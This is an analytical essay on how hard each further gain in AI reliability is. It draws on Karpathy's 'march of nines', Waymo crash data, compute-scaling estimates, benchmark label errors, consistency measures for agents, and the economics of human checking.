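The most useful evidence about next-token training by itself would come from testing a series of base models from one developer on new puzzles as their loss falls. OpenAI took a step toward this in late 2026, when it published the perplexity of its base models over time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". If OpenAI also published those models' scores on unfamiliar games, with worked examples in the prompt and no post-training, outsiders could see whether the models get better at learning new tasks as their predictions improve.

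## How hard is each further gain in reliability?

In 2023, Sutskever said that if language models disappointed economically, the best explanation would be poor reliability. Patel suggested that such models would be technologically mature and just not reliable enough. Sutskever replied that, in some sense, an unreliable system isn't mature.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, offered a rule of thumb in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called progress a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". By this rule, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Reaching 99% takes as much work again, and so does reaching 99.9%. Karpathy thought his team had got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months, but he wasn't sure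 of the number and didn't measure the work.

The rule is fairly optimistic, though people usually quote it as a warning. If Karpathy is right, going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes no more work than going from 90% to 99%. The work might instead multiply with each added nine.

### Two ways the cost could grow

Suppose reaching 90% reliability takes one unit of work. The table compares Karpathy's rule with one in which each further nine multiplies the total work by ten. The log-odds are the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

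| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 tries | Log-odds | Total work, same for each nine | Total work, multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 2.00 | 2 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3.00 | 3 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 4.00 | 4 | 1,000 |

One reason to expect a factor of about ten is that developers have to find a failure before they can fix it. When a system fails once in 10 tries, they need about 100 tries to find ten failures. When it fails once in 1,000, they need about 10,000. If each nine requires the same number of fixes, the number of tries needed to find the failures grows tenfold with each nine, while the work of fixing them stays constant.

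Both rules can therefore describe the same project. If a company's fleet of cars grows tenfold every two years, it will find rare failures ten times as fast, so its engineers may experience each nine as the same two years of work even as the company's costs keep multiplying. Karpathy was describing the engineers' experience, which doesn't tell us how the total cost grew.

The choice of measure also affects how progress looks on a chart. The success rate of the system in the table rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09, so it seems to have hit a ceiling. Failures per thousand fall by 90, then 9, then 0.9, which also looks like stalling. The log-odds rise by about 1 each time, which gives a nearly straight line. The average number of tries per failure goes from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so someone who plotted it might conclude that progress was speeding up dramatically.

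If the horizontal axis is time, none of these charts shows which rule holds for the work required, because spending usually grows over time too. Plotting log-odds against total work would help, because the line would stay straight under Karpathy's rule and flatten if each further gain took a multiple of the work of the one before.

### Forty years of self-driving cars

Karpathy got his intuition from self-driving, which has the longest public record of any attempt to make a neural network reliable in a dangerous job. He mentions a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a car from what is now Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was very close to ready. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

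A perfect drive is weak evidence that a car matches human drivers, because they are very reliable. According to Waymo, human drivers in the areas it serves have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. If we count each mile as a try, they succeed more than 99.999% of the time (five nines). A car that failed on one mile in 15 would still complete about half of its ten-mile demonstrations without a failure.

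By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. These are its crash rates per million miles:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.7 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 1.3 |

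By Waymo's own figures, its cars are roughly one nine more reliable than human drivers. The company adjusts the rates for human drivers to account for the neighborhoods where its cars drive and for injuries that people don't report to the police.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police, an improvement of half a nine, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

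The main result in *Rise of the machines* is based on only 64 Waymo crashes. Researchers had to read crash reports and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, a method the study calls unsustainable as fleets grow. They couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

We can also estimate how fast Waymo is still improving. The newsletter Understanding AI reported 34 Waymo crashes in which an airbag went off over 96 million miles through June 2025. Waymo's later figures imply about 80 over 271 million miles, so there were about 46 over the 175 million miles driven in the following year. The rate fell from 0.35 per million miles to 0.26, a gain of about an eighth of a nine in a year. At that pace a full nine would take about eight years, far longer than Karpathy's 20 to 30 months. But with so few crashes, the whole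 fall could be due to chance, and Waymo's mix of cities changed during the year.

Waymo may also be running out of crashes it can prevent. In the institute's study, its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's own data, crashes with injuries between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, while front-to-rear crashes are down 48% and make up about half of those that remain. A car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it, so some of these crashes resemble the irreducible loss in text prediction. The crash rate could therefore fall more slowly even if the software keeps improving.

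### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo's cars can request help from remote workers when it's unclear what to do. Karpathy says of the missing driver that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admits he doesn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo's crash rates measure how safe the cars and their helpers are together, so they don't show how often the cars need help or how reliably they drive by themselves.

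The rates also depend on which failures are counted. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes in six months under a federal rule that counts any physical contact. Many of these were trivial. In 41% of the collisions Waymo analyzed, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. But Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety specialist cited in the article, argues that overall safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

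A system can also become less reliable when conditions change. *Data*, a Tucson.com article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, reports that in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service there and in other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

Patel doubted that AI agents would repeat this slow history. Self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Giving a model a new job might therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because he thinks models still have many gaps and software engineering is much broader than driving. He agreed that software is far easier to change than physical things, but a mistake in important code can also do enormous damage,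 such as leaking millions of people's Social Security numbers.

The history of self-driving cars supports Karpathy's point that a good demonstration may come many years before a dependable product. It doesn't confirm that each added nine of reliability takes equal work, because nobody has published a consistently measured failure rate from the early demonstrations to the present, let alone how much work each improvement took.

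### A forecast of what lower error would cost

Image recognition has better records. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers on five tasks and estimated how much computation it had taken to reduce errors. On ImageNet, a test in which a network has to name what is in a photograph, they found:

computation ∝ (1 / error rate)^9

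Under this rule, halving the error rate takes about 500 times as much computation. Cutting it tenfold, which adds a nine of reliability, takes a billion times as much. The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9. A cruder measure of computation, based on the hardware and training time each paper reported, gave an exponent of about 14.

Thompson and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the computation needed for training to grow with at least the fourth power of the improvement in performance. In many statistical problems, error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many examples. If the network has to grow in proportion to the data, it also becomes 100 times as large. Training computation grows with the network's size multiplied by the number of examples, so it rises 10,000-fold. Real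 networks needed much more computation than this, which Thompson and colleagues took as a sign that better methods were possible.

They then forecast what lower error rates on ImageNet would cost:

| Error rate | Computation, relative to 2020 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | 1 | $1 million |
| 5% | 100,000 times | $100 billion |
| 1% | 10^14 times | $10^20 |

They didn't expect anyone to pay these amounts, and concluded that developers would have to find more efficient methods or progress would stall. An alternative formula fitted past results about equally well but implied that reaching the 5% target would take 10^13 times the computation, so the forecasts depended heavily on the choice of curve.

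A later result is consistent with the forecast once better algorithms are taken into account. In 2022, Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9.0%. According to the formula, that should have taken between 9 and 31 times as much computation as the best model of 2020, depending on the exponent. Judging from the number and speed of the chips, it took roughly 4 times as much. Thompson and colleagues had separately estimated that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation, which is enough to explain the difference.

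They didn't discuss how wrong labels affect the 5% target. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels on ImageNet's test images were wrong. A system that named every object correctly would disagree with those labels, so its measured error rate would be about 6%. Getting down to 5% might require learning to reproduce the labelers' mistakes.

These exponents describe how reliability improves when engineers train larger networks on more data of the same kind. In a simulation by Thompson and colleagues, only ten of 1,000 possible factors mattered. A model restricted to those ten needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy, while a model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500, or 175 with a method that favors simple explanations. When engineers find out why a system fails and collect examples of exactly that situation, they supply some of the knowledge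 about which factors matter. This may be why Karpathy's team could keep gaining nines without a billion times more computation for each.

### How many trials it takes

Very reliable systems are hard to measure because they rarely fail. If a system fails with probability f, independently on each try, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − f)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, testers need enough trials that a worse system would pass them all less than 5% of the time:

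n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

One failure along the way raises the number of trials needed by more than half:

| Claim to establish | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | About 30 | About 50 |
| Less than 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| Less than 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of perfect reliability, because a system that is 99% reliable has a 37% chance of getting 100 out of 100.

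Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that even Waymo hasn't driven enough to analyze fatal crashes separately, and the same arithmetic explains why. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and roughly 40,000 people die on the roads, which is about one death per 75 million miles. To show a lower rate, a company would need about 225 million miles without a death, or about 355 million with one. Federal reports list one death in a crash involving a Waymo car between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle.

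Testing AI agents on long tasks is expensive for the same reason. If each task takes a skilled person eight hours, 300 tasks represent 2,400 hours of work, more than a year for one full-time employee, and 3,000 tasks represent 12 years. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or longer. Running 30 tasks ten times each shows how often the agent fails at those tasks but provides little information about how it would do on a new task.

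### When the test is wrong

Faulty test questions lower the score a perfect system can get, and running more trials doesn't fix this. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a perfect system scores about 98%. Testers then can't tell a 99% reliable system from a 99.9% reliable one, and the better system may score lower if the other has memorized the wrong answers.

Errors in well-known tests are much more common than that. In τ-bench, a customer service simulation, an AI agent has to talk to a customer and change database records according to the company's rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. All the agents were significantly more accurate on the other 26 tasks. They also seemed better at judging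 their own answers, because the faulty tasks had made them look overconfident when they were right.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that developers had used for years to compare coding models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, which OpenAI left out because models usually solved them. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could partly reflect memory.

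In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them. The corrected hardest tier has 43 problems, so even a perfect score there would only show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than 7% of the time on problems like these.

Errors like these matter little when models score 20%, because most failures are real. As scores rise, faulty items make up a growing share of the apparent failures. Someone who sees progress level off at 85% should check the remaining problems for errors before concluding that they are hard.

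### Getting it right every time

The previous sections used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For users who can't tell which attempt is right, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at every task independently has a 90% chance of success, an agent's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. With a 99% chance per attempt, it is 92%. But if the agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

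τ-bench (2024) used this measure. Agents built on models such as GPT-4o succeeded at less than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and working with files. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, but small differences in how the hardware does its calculations can still change the output. Their main measure of consistency averages this over all tasks:

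(2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs of a task or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 with four successes and 0.04 with three.

They also made other changes to see what would disrupt the agents:

- They reworded the instructions, for example with typos and abbreviations, while keeping the meaning.
- They made 20% of the agents' calls to tools fail at first, with errors such as timeouts.
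- They changed the format of dates, field names and other data.
- They asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the request. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average accuracy better, but this doesn't guarantee that a user can tell which answers to check. For example, an agent that is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Newer models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than older models' did on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

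Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and the accuracy of stated confidence into one reliability score. Across models released over 24 months, the score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models became substantially more accurate. The team concludes that developers need to work on reliability directly and can't expect it to follow from greater ability.

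That conclusion is plausible, but the study's score doesn't measure the kind of reliability that Karpathy counts in nines. Under its formula, an agent that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Models pass through this inconsistent range as they start to solve harder tasks, so some of the lag comes from the measure itself. Small models may score as consistent because they fail every time at tasks they can't do. The study is better evidence that successes are still hard to predict than that failure rates have stopped falling.

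### Tasks that take a working day

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A headline success rate can include tasks completed with help. If an agent completed 80% of such tasks and 55% of those successes needed help, it would have completed only 36% by itself. The reported share of tasks needing intervention doesn't show how much help people gave, which might have been a single sentence or an afternoon of debugging.

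METR's results allow a rough forecast for its own tasks. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as in the most recent report, an agent would reach eight hours around October 2026. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2027.

The same method can estimate how long each additional nine takes to reach. Under Ord's constant failure rate, cutting failures tenfold on tasks of a fixed length requires a horizon about ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. That takes one year at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. If horizons double steadily, nines would therefore arrive at regular intervals, as Karpathy says. But developers' computing budgets grew enormously while those horizons were doubling, so this is not evidence that each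 nine costs the same. Ord's formula also overestimates the 80% horizons of recent models, so high reliability may come later than this estimate.

### When the last nines matter

Some jobs never need a third nine. Suppose an AI agent saves a company $20 whenever it processes an invoice correctly, and nobody checks its work. The company breaks even when the failure rate is:

saving / (saving + cost of a mistake)

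| Cost of a mistake | Highest failure rate worth accepting |
|---|---|
| $180 | 10% |
| $1,980 | 1% |
| $19,980 | 0.1% |

If a mistake is ten times as harmful, a system needs roughly one more nine of reliability. This is why Karpathy expects driving and important software to take longer to automate than casual programming, where a bug may waste only a few minutes.

The value of greater reliability depends on whether people check the agent's work. Suppose a mistake costs $1,980, but an employee can check an invoice for $5 and catches every error. With checking, the company gains $13 per invoice at 90% reliability, $14.80 at 99% and $14.98 at 99.9%, so improving the agent adds little while checking continues. Once the failure rate falls below about 0.25%, however, checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents. At 99.9%, the company can stop checking and gain $18 per invoice. Another nine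 of reliability is therefore worth most when it lets people stop double-checking, which was the cost Sutskever worried about.

If checking takes almost no effort, as when a program verifies a proof, the company can keep doing it and may never need those nines. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. The same failure rate could be unacceptable in a customer service agent that issues refunds without review.

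Human checkers also get worse as systems get better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that the monotony of supervising partially automated cars, which need an alert driver at all times, can cause attention fatigue. Many drivers also trust these systems too much. Someone who reviews an agent's work and finds a mistake in every tenth document will probably keep looking. If only one document in a thousand contains a mistake, the reviewer may be approving documents unread by the time it appears. Raising the agent's reliability from 90% to 99.9% could therefore reduce the mistakes that reach customers by much less than a factor of 100.

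Another standard is the human error rate. If clerks misread 2% of invoices, an agent that misreads 1% is an improvement, and waiting for 99.99% accuracy would mean accepting more errors in the meantime. But equal error rates don't always mean equal risk, because copies of one model may all misread a new invoice format before anyone notices the first error, while clerks usually make different mistakes at different times.
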